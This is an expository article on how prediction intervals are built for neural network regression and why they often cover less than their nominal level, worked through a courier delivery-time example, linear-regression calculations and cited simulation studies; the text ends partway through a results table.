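# Prediction intervals for neural networks: how they are built and why they often undercover

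## What a prediction interval promises

A prediction interval is a range, calculated from data, that should contain one future outcome with a stated probability. A courier firm might tell its customers that a parcel will arrive in 35 to 60 minutes, meaning that 95 out of 100 such forecasts are correct. If the firm gave only a single number, such as 47 minutes, customers could not tell whether to expect an error of two minutes or twenty.

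A neural network ordinarily gives only a single number as its prediction. In regression, the task is to predict a numerical outcome Y from an input x (here the distance, the hour and the weather), and the network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step, using a small batch of past cases each time, to reduce the squared differences between the network's outputs and the observed outcomes. Squared error is a sensible target because, as Wu and Politis (2025) recall in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, the function of the input with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average outcome at that input. A network trained this way estimates that mean, but it does not estimate how far a single outcome may fall from it.

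A prediction interval at input x is a range [L(x), U(x)] with width U(x) − L(x). Its nominal level is the stated probability, 1 − α, so a 95% interval has α = 0.05. Its coverage is the actual probability that the outcome lies between L(x) and U(x). The nominal level is a choice, but coverage depends on the data, the network and the method, and must be measured or proved. Coverage below the nominal level is called undercoverage. If a 95% interval contains only 88% of outcomes, it misses 12 in 100 instead of 5, more than twice the intended rate. Parrella and Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, call the problem "notorious".

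### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A prediction interval is a range for the next outcome, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a mean. Suppose a firm has recorded n delivery times on one route, and these times follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation of 10 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 × 10/√n. The 95% prediction interval for the next delivery time is the same average plus or minus 1.96 × 10 × √(1 + 1/n).

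| Deliveries recorded | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval for the next delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ± 3.9 minutes | ± 20.0 minutes |
| 2,500 | ± 0.39 minutes | ± 19.6 minutes |
| without limit | shrinks to a point | ± 19.6 minutes |

With enough records, the firm can estimate the mean as precisely as it likes. But more records don't reduce the variation caused by traffic lights and slow lifts, so the prediction interval stops shrinking at 19.6. In the interval's formula, the 1 under the square root represents the variation between deliveries, and the 1/n represents the error in the estimated mean.

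The literature does not always distinguish prediction intervals from confidence intervals. Ben Arie and Gorfine (2024), in *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning*, define a "point-wise confidence interval (also known as a prediction interval)" by the probability that it contains the outcome y, which makes it a prediction interval. Their next example uses the same term for a range for a patient's probability of surviving past a fixed date, which is a confidence interval in the usual sense because nobody observes that probability. Readers can tell which kind is meant by checking whether the range is defined by its probability of containing an outcome, as a prediction interval is, or an unknown parameter or function value, as a confidence interval is.

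### The predictive root

The two terms under the square root have counterparts in any regression. Let f(x) be the true regression function, the mean outcome at x, and let ε be the noise, the amount by which an individual outcome departs from that mean. Then Y = f(x) + ε. Write f̂(x) for the fitted network's prediction. Subtracting it from both sides gives

Y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − f̂(x)].

In *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks*, Wu (2026) calls the left-hand side the predictive root, a term from earlier work on bootstrap forecasting. The bracketed term is the estimation error. If the true mean time for a delivery is 50 minutes, the network predicts 47 and the parcel arrives after 48, then the noise is −2, the estimation error is +3 and the predictive root is +1.

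The two errors partly cancelled in that delivery, but over many deliveries they do not. The noise in a new outcome is independent of a network fitted to earlier data, so the mean squares of the two errors add. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 minutes and the estimation error has a root mean square of 3 minutes, the total prediction error has a root mean square of √(16 + 9) = 5 minutes. An interval that accounts only for the noise is too narrow, because its width is based on 4 minutes instead of 5.

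Estimation error has three sources, which have different remedies. The first is the sample, since a different month of deliveries would have produced a somewhat different network. The second is the training run, since the same data with different initial weights or batch order also yield a different network. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) formalizes this by treating the random seed as another input to the training algorithm. The third is systematic bias, the gap between the true function and the average of the networks that the procedure would produce over all possible samples and seeds.

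Continue with the delivery whose true mean is 50 minutes. Suppose that the average prediction over all samples and seeds is 48.5, that the average over seeds for the sample in hand is 47.6, and that the one network the firm actually trained predicts 47. The estimation error of 3 minutes then consists of 1.5 from bias, 0.9 from the sample and 0.6 from the training run. For the mean square, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, separate the sample and run parts by the law of total variance. With D for the data set and γ for the seed, and the bias added, this gives

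mean square of the estimation error = bias² + Var_D(E_γ[f̂(x)]) + E_D[Var_γ(f̂(x))].

The middle term is the variance of the seed-averaged prediction across data sets. The last term is the variance between seeds on one data set, averaged over data sets.

More data normally reduces the sample part. According to Jiménez and colleagues, the run part can persist even with unlimited data. Averaging many runs removes most of it, and Ben Arie and Gorfine found 100 runs enough for their purpose. Bias is harder to reduce. Part of it arises when no network of the chosen kind can represent f, and a large network makes that part small. Another part comes from regularisation, the penalties and other restraints that keep a network from fitting the noise, and a larger network does not remove it.

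All of this can be measured in a simulation. Jiménez and colleagues took an artificial process with a known true function f from earlier work, drew 20 data sets from it, and trained ten networks on each. The courier firm has one data set and does not know f. It can retrain with new seeds as often as its computing time allows, but it can only imitate drawing new samples, and it cannot observe the bias directly.

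### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the machine-learning literature discusses these matters as aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which is due to missing knowledge. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty statistically, as the variance of Y given x, and classifies everything else as epistemic. By that definition, ε is aleatoric and all of the estimation error is epistemic.

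Noise is irreducible, however, only relative to the variables on record. Gruber and colleagues use the example of a fair die, whose roll is the textbook case of pure chance but would become predictable if someone could measure the die's starting position and every movement. For the courier, a live feed of the traffic lights would let a network predict some of what was previously noise.

Researchers disagree most openly about bias. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. One school counts the misfit as aleatoric, because no amount of data will remove it as long as the model is a line. Another objects that a curved model would remove it. Both schools agree on the size of the misfit but disagree about whether to call it aleatoric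 or epistemic.

Jiménez and colleagues show that error from a poor fit tends to be counted as noise. Their test curve oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. They trained several networks, each with one output for the mean and one for the noise variance. On the left, the regularised networks missed the oscillation. The estimated noise rose to account for the misfit, while the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is based on disagreement between the networks, stayed low. If, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and the networks are all off by 3, the mean squared error is 4² + 3² = 25, and a variance output fitted to those errors tends towards 25 rather than the true noise variance of 16.

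Other critics doubt that two labels are enough. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find that each label is used for several distinct mathematical quantities. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which supposedly separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Their main example is an image classifier, so the figures may not apply to regression. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, quotes a source that equates aleatoric with statistical uncertainty and epistemic with systematic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against this because one pair of terms classifies uncertainty by its source and the other by its nature.

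How the parts of the error are classified matters less for coverage than the amount of debate suggests. Coverage depends on the total predictive variance, which is 25 in the example however the 9 is classified. But an interval built from separate estimates can be too narrow if none of them includes some part of the error. Adding the widths of intervals for the separate parts doesn't give the right width either, because the total comes from adding their variances. In the example, the noise alone requires ± 7.8 minutes at the 95% level and a normally distributed estimation error alone requires ± 5.9, but together they require ± 9.8.

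### Three kinds of coverage

The meaning of "95% coverage" depends on what the probability is averaged over. Marginal coverage is averaged over the draws of the training data, any calibration data (cases held back to set the interval's width) and the new case. Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage if the calibration and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

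A firm that has trained its network wants to know the coverage over future deliveries for the model and calibration set it actually has. This is training-conditional coverage, and it can differ drastically from marginal coverage. Bian and Barber describe a worst case in which 5% of training sets lead to intervals that never contain the outcome and the other 95% lead to intervals that always do. Marginal coverage is then exactly 95%, but one firm in twenty has worthless intervals. An engineer can estimate training-conditional coverage by counting how often the intervals contain the outcome on a fresh test set. With 1,000 test cases and a true coverage of 95%, the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points either way.

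Conditional coverage is coverage among cases with the same input x. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges can have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients. Patients care about coverage for people like themselves, but no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution with intervals of useful length.

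An invented case shows how ordinary the failure can be. Four fifths of the courier's parcels go to city addresses, where delivery times vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The remaining fifth go to mountain villages, where the standard deviation is 14. Suppose that the network predicts both means perfectly, and that the firm attaches the same ± 10.3 minutes to every prediction. With normal noise the interval contains 99% of the city deliveries and 54% of the mountain ones. Overall coverage is

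0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90,

just what a 90% interval should have. There is no estimation error in this example at all, and a check on the total would find nothing wrong. Only a count by group exposes the villages, and the firm has to think of the grouping first. For a single exact input even that is out of reach, since with continuous inputs the same x hardly ever occurs twice.

### Why width belongs beside coverage

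Coverage alone is easy to obtain. Suppose a "90% interval" ignores the data and is, at random, the whole number line with probability 90% and empty otherwise. It contains the outcome with probability exactly 90%, for every input and every distribution, so it passes every coverage test in the previous section, but it gives the customer no information about the outcome. This interval is an extreme case of a construction that Barber and colleagues use as a benchmark.

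Less extreme methods can also overcover. Ben Arie and Gorfine point to the discriminative jackknife, an earlier procedure whose intervals could reach 100% coverage at a nominal 90% in its developers' own experiments. Such intervals are safe but wider than necessary, and narrower ones with 90% coverage would tell the user more.

Width alone is also misleading. With normal noise and a known mean, a range that covers only 90% is 16% narrower than one that covers 95%, so a method can look sharper by undercovering. A comparison of widths is fair only between methods with about the same coverage. Average width can also hide differences between groups. If the courier gave city customers ± 6.6 minutes and mountain customers ± 23, both groups would have 90% coverage, and the average width would be 19.7 minutes, slightly less than the 20.6 of the uniform interval that undercovered the villages.

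## The standard interval built from residuals

The simplest way to put an interval around a network's prediction is to measure the network's errors on cases with known outcomes. After training, the courier firm runs each past delivery through the network again and subtracts the prediction from the recorded time to get the residuals, eᵢ = Yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ). The firm uses them to calculate one width, which it applies to every new prediction.

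### Three ways to set the width

Quantiles of the residuals require the fewest assumptions. The firm sorts the absolute residuals of the n training cases from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 1,000 deliveries and a 95% level, this is the 951st. If that residual is 7.8 minutes and the network predicts 47, the interval runs from 39.2 to 54.8 minutes. Parcels tend to be very late more often than very early, so the firm may prefer to keep the residuals' signs and use the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. If those are −6 and +10 minutes, the interval runs from 41 to 57 minutes.

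A shortcut is to compute the residuals' standard deviation, s = √(Σeᵢ²/n), and assume the errors are normally distributed. The interval is then f̂(x) ± z·s, with z = 1.96 for a 95% level.

Both of these intervals have the same width for a city flat and a mountain village. For the width to vary, the standard deviation has to depend on x, and Wu and Politis, in their paper of September 2025, obtain it from two conditional moments. One network learns to predict Y and gives μ̂(x), an estimate of the mean outcome at x. Another learns to predict Y² and gives κ̂(x), an estimate of the mean squared outcome at x. A variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, so the interval is

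μ̂(x) ± z·√(κ̂(x) − μ̂(x)²).

This formula subtracts one large number from another, so a small error in either can make the estimated variance badly wrong. For a delivery with a mean of 50 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, the mean square is 2,516 and the squared mean is 2,500. If μ̂(x) is too high by only 0.2 minutes and κ̂(x) is correct, the estimated variance is negative. Subtracting a typical delivery time from all the outcomes before training and training the other network on squared residuals instead of squared outcomes each reduce this sensitivity.

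| Width set by | Assumes normal noise | Same width for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Residual quantiles | no | yes |
| One residual standard deviation | yes | yes |
| Standard deviation that depends on x | yes | no |

To forecast stock-market volatility, Parrella and Wu take a time-varying standard deviation from a recurrent network and multiply it by random errors to simulate future returns. They draw the errors either from a normal distribution or from the model's own residuals, which have the fatter tails typical of financial data. Every simulated path uses the same fitted network, so the spread of simulated returns includes noise but not estimation error. They add a separate step to widen the intervals.

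### The argument for it

The case for a residual-based interval has three premises:

1. The residuals have the same distribution as the noise.
2. The estimation error is small enough to ignore, so that a new outcome misses the prediction only because of noise.
3. The noise has the shape, and the dependence on x, that the formula assumes.

If all of these are true, an interval wide enough to contain 95% of the residuals also contains 95% of the noise, and therefore 95% of new outcomes.

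A large enough sample can make the first two true. Each training residual is the noise in that case plus the estimation error at its input, eᵢ = εᵢ + [f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ)]. If the method is consistent, meaning that f̂ converges to f as the sample grows, the estimation error shrinks to zero. The residuals then approach the noise, and so do the errors on new cases. Steinberger and Leeb (2018), in *Conditional predictive inference for high-dimensional stable algorithms*, accept that intervals from ordinary residuals usually work in this setting, although their paper concerns settings where consistency fails.

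More data does not correct a wrong assumption about the noise. Suppose delivery times have exponential noise, shifted to have mean zero, with a long tail of late parcels and a firm limit on how early one can be. An interval of ± 1.96 standard deviations then covers 94.8% of deliveries, close to the nominal 95%, but every miss is a late parcel. At other levels, the overall coverage is wrong too. The nominal 99% interval covers 97.2%, so it misses nearly three times as often as intended, and the nominal 80% interval covers 90%. Residual quantiles would adapt to this shape but not to noise that is larger in the mountains, while the moment formula would do the reverse.

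Wu and Politis call an interval asymptotically valid if its coverage converges to the nominal level as the sample size goes to infinity. Their moment formula has this property when the noise is normal and both μ̂ and κ̂ are consistent. The definition does not specify how large a sample is needed for coverage to be within, say, one point of the target, and an asymptotically valid interval can still undercover at every finite sample size. In Wu and Politis's own simulations, the formula undercovers even with normal data and a large sample. Consistency is also not guaranteed if the model grows along with the data.

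### The exact interval for linear regression

Linear regression has an interval that needs no limit. The model is Y = x′β + ε, where x is a list of p input values, β is a list of p unknown coefficients and ε is normal noise with the same variance σ² everywhere. Write β̂ for the least-squares estimate and X for the table of training inputs, with n rows and p columns. The interval at a new input x is

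x′β̂ ± t·σ̂·√(1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x), with σ̂² = Σeᵢ²/(n − p).

The standard interval differs from f̂(x) ± z·s in three places. It divides the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n, because a model with p free coefficients can fit some of the noise, which makes the residuals too small. It replaces z with t, a quantile of Student's t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom, which is slightly wider than the normal because σ̂ is an estimate. With 80 degrees of freedom, t is 1.990 instead of 1.960. The square root adds the estimation error through the term x′(X′X)⁻¹x, which is the variance of that error at x divided by σ². This term replaces the 1/n in the courier's interval for a single route.

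The term x′(X′X)⁻¹x grows as x moves away from most of the training inputs, so the interval widens for unusual inputs even though the noise variance is constant. If the model's assumptions hold, coverage is exactly 1 − α at every x and for every sample size above p.

"Exact" coverage is still an average over training samples. A firm whose sample happens to give a low σ̂ gets intervals that are too narrow and cannot tell that they are. Steinberger and Leeb prove that, even if the noise variance has only two possible values, no interval that adds limits calculated from the sample to a linear prediction can have exactly the nominal coverage for every sample.

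Neural networks have no such formula. Their predictions are not linear in the weights, and a network often has more weights than training cases, which would make n − p negative. The usual residual-based interval for a network omits all three corrections.

### A worked example: 100 cases, 20 coefficients

Linear regression can show how much the corrections matter, since everything in it can be calculated. This example has n = 100 training cases, p = 20 coefficients, normally distributed inputs and normal noise with variance 1. The linear model is correct, so there is no bias. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives the formulas.

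The expected sum of squared training residuals is (n − p)σ² = 80. The mean square is therefore

80/100 = 1 − 0.2 = 0.80, and its root is 0.894.

For a new case, the expected squared error is

1 + p/n + (p/n)·(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) = 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 21/79 = 1.253, and its square root is 1.119.

The same 0.2 appears in both calculations with opposite signs. Least squares pulls the fitted line towards the noise in the training cases, which makes the training residuals smaller than the noise. A new outcome has different noise, so this shift in the line adds to the error instead of reducing it. The remaining 0.053 arises because new cases have new inputs, often where training data are sparse. Rosset and Tibshirani found in simulations that this part can be considerably larger when the inputs have long tails.

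The nominal 95% interval built from the residual standard deviation has a half-width of 1.96 × 0.894 = 1.753. The actual error has a standard deviation of 1.119, so the half-width is 1.753/1.119 = 1.57 standard deviations. A normal variable falls within 1.57 standard deviations of its mean 88% of the time, so the interval's actual coverage is 88%.

Now suppose the analyst knows the exact noise level, so that the half-width is 1.96. Then 1.96/1.119 = 1.75, and coverage is 92%. Of the seven points lost by the residual-based interval, about four come from residuals that are too small and three from the missing estimation error. Correcting the noise estimate alone, for example by dividing by n − p, therefore cannot bring coverage back to 95%. The exact interval has a typical half-width of 1.990 × 1.119 = 2.23, 27% wider than the residual-based one.

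More data reduces the undercoverage if the model stays the same size. With the same 20 coefficients and 1,000 cases, the residual-based interval covers 94.5%. But if the analyst fits a larger model to the larger sample, keeping one coefficient for every five cases, coverage stays at 88% however large the sample becomes, because the residual variance remains near 0.80 and the error variance near 1.25. Steinberger and Leeb study this second setting, which is more relevant to neural networks because people usually make them larger when they have more data.

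### When the network fits its training data almost perfectly

A flexible network can absorb much more than a fifth of the noise variance. Suppose the courier's network has enough weights to reproduce its training delivery times to within about 0.1 minutes, but its errors on new deliveries still have a root mean square of 5 minutes, as in the earlier example. The residual-based 95% interval is then ± 0.2 minutes and contains about 3% of new delivery times.

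In a simulation in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues fitted least squares to 100 training cases, increased the number of inputs from 5 to 200, and aimed for 90% coverage. The coverage of the residual-based interval fell drastically as the number of inputs grew. With 100 or more inputs, the model fitted the training data exactly, so all the residuals were zero and the interval had zero width and zero coverage.

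A network can still predict well when its interval has collapsed. Barber and colleagues point to earlier work on models that fit their training data exactly and still predict new cases well, provided that the number of inputs is large enough compared with the number of cases. R Documentation's *forecast.nnetar {forecast}*, the help page for a function that forecasts time series with neural networks, warns that an overfitted network can have arbitrarily small residuals and so give misleadingly narrow intervals. It suggests using residuals from outside the training sample.

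Barber and colleagues also state two conditions that must hold for training residuals to be good enough. The first, which they call in-sample stability, is that the prediction at a training input hardly changes when that case is removed from the training data. The second, out-of-sample stability, is that the prediction at a new input hardly changes when any one training case is removed. Overfitting breaks in-sample stability but can leave out-of-sample stability intact.

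The clearest example is a method that predicts the outcome of the nearest training case. Each training case is its own nearest neighbour, so its residual is zero, and removing it replaces the prediction there with another case's outcome. For a new input, removing one of 10,000 training cases changes the prediction only if that case is the nearest, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Heavily trained networks resemble this method to the extent that they memorise individual cases.

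### Held-out residuals

The direct remedy is for the firm to set aside some of its deliveries, train the network on the rest, and calculate residuals on those it set aside. Each held-out residual is a draw from the distribution of the predictive root, which includes both noise and estimation error. This is the distribution required for the interval, so the firm no longer has to assume that residuals behave like noise or that estimation error is negligible.

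This holds only if the held-out cases play no part in training. If the firm uses them to decide when to stop training or to choose among twenty network designs, their residuals also become somewhat too small.

Holding out data leaves fewer cases for training, which makes the model less accurate and the interval wider. If the analyst in the worked example trains on 50 cases and holds out the other 50, the error variance rises from 1.253 to 1 + 20/29 = 1.690, and the half-width from about 2.2 to 2.55. The wider interval correctly reflects the model's error, but training on all 100 cases would have given a better model. The interval can widen far more when the model is large for its data. Steinberger and Leeb work out a case with 0.4 coefficients per observation and noise that takes only the values −1 and 1. A 95% interval from a half-and-half split has a length of about 9, compared with 4.7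 for an interval that uses all the data for training.

### Leave-one-out residuals

That shorter interval comes from leave-one-out residuals. For each training case i, the analyst removes the case, refits the model to the other n − 1, and records the error in predicting Yᵢ. The endpoints of the interval are the full model's prediction plus quantiles of these n residuals. This method uses every case for both training and testing, but never tests a fit on a case used to train it.

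Steinberger and Leeb (2016), in *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables*, explain why leave-one-out residuals work where other resampling methods fail. Those methods first estimate the distribution of the noise, and that estimate is unreliable when there are many coefficients. Leave-one-out residuals estimate the distribution of the prediction error directly, without separating the noise from the estimation error.

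Least squares gives the leave-one-out residual without refitting. It equals eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ measures how strongly case i's outcome affects its own fitted value. The hᵢ average p/n, which is 0.2 in the worked example. A typical residual therefore grows from 0.894 to 0.894/0.8 = 1.118, almost exactly the typical error of 1.119 on a new case.

| Interval in the worked example | Typical half-width | Coverage |
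|---|---|---|
| Training residuals | 1.75 | 88% |
| Noise level known exactly | 1.96 | 92% |
| Leave-one-out residuals | 2.20 | about 95% |
| Exact formula | 2.23 | 95% |
| Held-out residuals, model trained on 50 cases | 2.55 | about 95% |

In their 2018 paper, Steinberger and Leeb extend the result well beyond linear models. Coverage conditional on the training sample approaches the nominal level if removing one training case hardly changes the prediction at a new input and the estimation error stays bounded, even if that error does not vanish. Their error bound also implies that a more stable method can be less accurate and still give equally reliable intervals.

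The evidence on actual networks is encouraging but limited. Barber and colleagues trained small neural networks, among other models, on 200 cases at a time from data on crime rates, blog comments and medical visits, using 20 random splits of each data set. Leave-one-out intervals had coverage very close to the 90% target, while intervals from training residuals fell short in some settings. Two hundred cases is a small training set for a neural network, probably chosen partly because refitting takes a lot of computation.

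### What these residuals leave unrepaired

Leave-one-out intervals fail when the fit is unstable. In a simulation by Barber and colleagues with 100 cases and 100 inputs, removing one case changed the least-squares fit so much that the refitted models' errors were a poor estimate of the full model's error. The intervals covered about 50% of new cases instead of 90%. The same group's jackknife+ method, which also uses the refitted models' predictions for the new case, kept its coverage in this simulation.

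Computing time is also an obstacle, because networks have no equivalent of the least-squares shortcut and n training cases require n additional training runs. For 10,000 deliveries and a network that takes ten minutes to train, that is 69 days on one machine. Gao, Raskutti and Willet (2023), in *Fast, Distribution-free Predictive Inference for Neural Networks with Coverage Guarantees*, train one network and approximate each leave-one-out network by a linear adjustment. They add random noise to the training steps to limit the influence of any single case. Coverage was good in their experiments, but the theoretical guarantee is much weaker. At the noise settings they give as examples, and with perfect stability, a nominal 95% interval has a guaranteed coverage of 1 − 0.10 − 3√0.021, or 47%.

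Neither kind of residual adapts the interval to the individual case. At the 90% level, a large set of held-out residuals would give the delivery firm the same uniform ± 10.3 minutes that covered 99% of city deliveries and 54% of mountain ones. Steinberger and Leeb suggest dividing each leave-one-out residual by an estimate of the standard deviation at its input, taking quantiles of the scaled residuals, and multiplying those quantiles by the estimated standard deviation at the new input. The mountain villages then get wider intervals than the city, provided the standard deviation is estimated well enough to distinguish them.

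## How estimation error lowers coverage

Estimation error lowers coverage even when a network's predictions are too high as often as they are too low and the errors average zero. Suppose delivery times vary normally around their true mean with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. If the prediction equals the true mean, an interval of ± 7.84 minutes contains 95% of deliveries and leaves 2.5% outside at each end. If the prediction is 3 minutes too low, the upper limit is only 4.84 minutes above the true mean, and 11.3% of parcels arrive later than that. The lower limit is 10.84 minutes below the mean, and 0.3% arrive earlier. The error adds about 9 percentage points of misses at the upper end and removes only about 2 at the lower end, so coverage falls to 88%. Coverage is also 88% when the prediction is 3 minutes too high.

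The gain is smaller than the loss because a shifted interval loses a stretch just inside one of its original limits and gains an equally long stretch just outside the other, further from the mean, where outcomes are rarer. Errors in the width also lower average coverage. Half-widths that are 20% too small cover 88.3% of deliveries, and half-widths that are 20% too large cover 98.1%. A method that produces each half the time has the right width on average but covers only 93.2%.

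### A formula for the loss

Let g be the density of the noise at a given input, symmetric around zero with a single peak, and let G be its cumulative distribution function. Let q be the true half-width, so that the noise lies within ± q with probability 1 − α. The fitted interval is f̂(x) ± (q + δ), where δ is the error in the half-width, and its centre is off by the estimation error e = f(x) − f̂(x). The interval contains the outcome if the noise lies between −(q + δ) − e and (q + δ) − e. Because g is symmetric, the probability of this is

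G(q + δ − e) + G(q + δ + e) − 1.

For a small shift h, G(q + h) is approximately G(q) + g(q)h + ½g′(q)h². Adding the two expansions cancels the terms in e alone and the products of e and δ. Averaging over training samples and training runs then gives

coverage ≈ (1 − α) + 2g(q)E[δ] + g′(q)(E[e²] + E[δ²]).

The middle term is the effect of intervals that are too short or too long on average. The last term always lowers coverage, because a single-peaked density is falling at q, so g′(q) is negative. Errors are squared in this term, so those in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. All three parts of the estimation error (bias, sample and training run) contribute to E[e²], and a given amount of mean square lowers coverage by the same amount whichever part it comes from.

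If the noise is normal with variance σ², g′(q) equals −q·g(q)/σ². A 95% interval with exactly the right half-width for the noise loses about 11.5 × E[e²]/σ² percentage points of coverage.

| Variance ratio r | Coverage by the formula | Exact coverage if e is normal | Extra width that restores 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.10 | 93.9% | 93.8% | 4.9% |
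| 0.25 | 92.1% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| 0.56 | 88.6% | 88.3% | 25% |

The linear regression with 100 cases and 20 coefficients had r = 0.253. For an analyst who knows the noise level, the formula gives a loss of 2.9 points and coverage of 92.1%, while the exact calculation gives 92.0%. The formula is less accurate for the interval built from training residuals, whose half-width was also 0.207 too small. For that interval, it gives 89.2% instead of 88.3%. Most of the difference comes from a third-order term in δe², because a misplaced centre lowers coverage more when the interval is already too short.

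Estimation error increases the miss rate by a larger factor at high nominal levels. At r = 0.25, a 90% interval misses 14% of outcomes instead of 10%, while a 99% interval misses 2.1%, more than twice the intended 1%.

The terms in e no longer cancel when the distribution is asymmetric. If late parcels have a longer tail than early ones, for example, the density is higher at the early limit of an equal-tailed interval than at the late one. Random errors still average out to first order, but bias does not, so predictions that are consistently slightly too low raise coverage, and predictions that are consistently slightly too high lower it by more than the formula suggests.

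In *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020) give a general version of this result for the plug-in method, which treats an estimated parameter as if it were the true one. They show that a one-sided limit based on n cases has coverage 1 − α + c/n plus smaller terms. The constant c combines two products: the estimator's bias times the slope of coverage as a function of the parameter, and half the estimator's variance times the curvature of that function. An analyst who knew c could remove the leading error by aiming for a level of 1 − α − c/n, but c usually has no closed form.

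### When the loss fades

In a well-specified linear regression with p coefficients and n cases, where n is much larger than p, r is about p/n. Misplaced centres then lower coverage by about 11.5 × p/n points. Training residuals are too small by a matching amount, so an interval built from them loses about another 11.5 × p/n points, for a total of about 23 × p/n. With 20 coefficients and 1,000 cases, the total loss is about half a point. Keeping it to half a point takes about 46 cases per coefficient.

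Parrella and Wu point out that the estimation error shrinks only as 1/√n, so it is not negligible in small samples. The loss of coverage shrinks faster, as 1/n, because it depends on the square of that error. An estimation error with a standard deviation one tenth that of the noise lowers coverage by about a tenth of a percentage point, and one half as large as the noise lowers it by three points. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) derives the same 1/n rate for time series forecasts, for coverage conditional on the series already observed.

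Neural networks may need far more data than linear regression to reduce estimation error by the same factor. Wu proves an upper bound on a network's mean squared estimation error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks at best like n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of cases, s measures the smoothness of the true function and d is the number of inputs. With s = 2 and d = 5, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 3,200 times as much data, whereas linear regression needs ten times as much, though networks may do better than the bound. The proof also requires the number of cases to exceed a measure of the network's complexity that grows at least as fast as its number of weights, so it does not cover the very large networks now in common use.

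### When it does not

When a model grows in proportion to its data, r stays constant, which is why coverage in the linear example stayed at 88% with one coefficient for every five cases. The loss of coverage can persist even if the model stays the same size.

One cause of estimation error is variation between training runs, which can remain even with unlimited data. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) traces this variation to random starting weights, the order of the training cases and possibly the finite training time. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, it disappears if data are unlimited and optimisation is ideal.

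Bias lowers coverage through E[e²], but it also enlarges the residuals, so a method that takes its width from residuals produces wider intervals. With a noise standard deviation of 4 minutes and a bias of 3, the variance estimate tends towards 25, as before. The resulting half-width of 9.8 minutes covers 95.5% of deliveries despite the misplaced centre. Jiménez and colleagues treat this inflation of the noise estimate as a defect, which it is for anyone who wants to separate noise from ignorance, but it partly offsets the coverage lost to bias. Sampling error makes the training residuals smaller, so the intervals don't widen to compensate for it.

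Variance estimates are also noisy, and the noise lowers coverage most when the interval's width depends on the input. A single standard deviation calculated from 2,000 independent errors has a relative error of about 1.6%, which barely lowers coverage. If the firm estimates the spread for each mountain village from the 20 nearest comparable deliveries, the relative error is about 16%. A nominal 95% interval then covers 93.6%, even if every mean is known exactly. An interval that adapts to the input can therefore improve conditional coverage in the villages and still cover less than 95% of outcomes on average.

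Some prediction intervals miss their nominal coverage however much data is collected. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) proves this for plug-in intervals for the number of failures still to come among units already under observation. It can also happen when forecasting a total. Suppose the courier has 1,000 recorded times for one route and uses their average to forecast the total time of the next 1,000 deliveries. If σ is the standard deviation of one delivery time, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√1,000. The average has a standard error of σ/√1,000, and forecasting the total multiplies that error by 1,000, which adds a second error with a standard deviation of σ√1,000. A 95% interval based only on the noise therefore covers about 83%, and it would still cover about 83% with a million deliveries recorded and a million to forecast.

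### A simulation with neural networks

Wu and Politis measured the loss of coverage for their two-moment interval, whose variance estimate is κ̂(x) − μ̂(x)². They used this interval as the benchmark for their own calibrated interval. They simulated six models with five independent normal inputs. In Models 1 to 3, the mean outcome is X₁² + sin(X₂ + X₃) and the noise has constant variance. The noise is normal in Model 1, has the fatter tails of Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom in Model 2, and is skewed in Model 3. Models 4 to 6 have a different curved mean and the same three noise shapes, but the noise grows with the squares of two inputs.

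Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, with 10 to 50 neurons each. For every setting, the experiment used 500 simulated data sets for training and 2,000 test inputs for evaluating the intervals, which had a nominal level of 95%. Coverage at each input was calculated from 5,000 simulated outcomes.

| Model | n = 2,000, width 10 | n = 2,000, width 50 | n = 10,000, width 10 | n = 10,000, width 50 |
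|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: normal noise | 0.916 | 0.887 | 0.918 | 0.908 |
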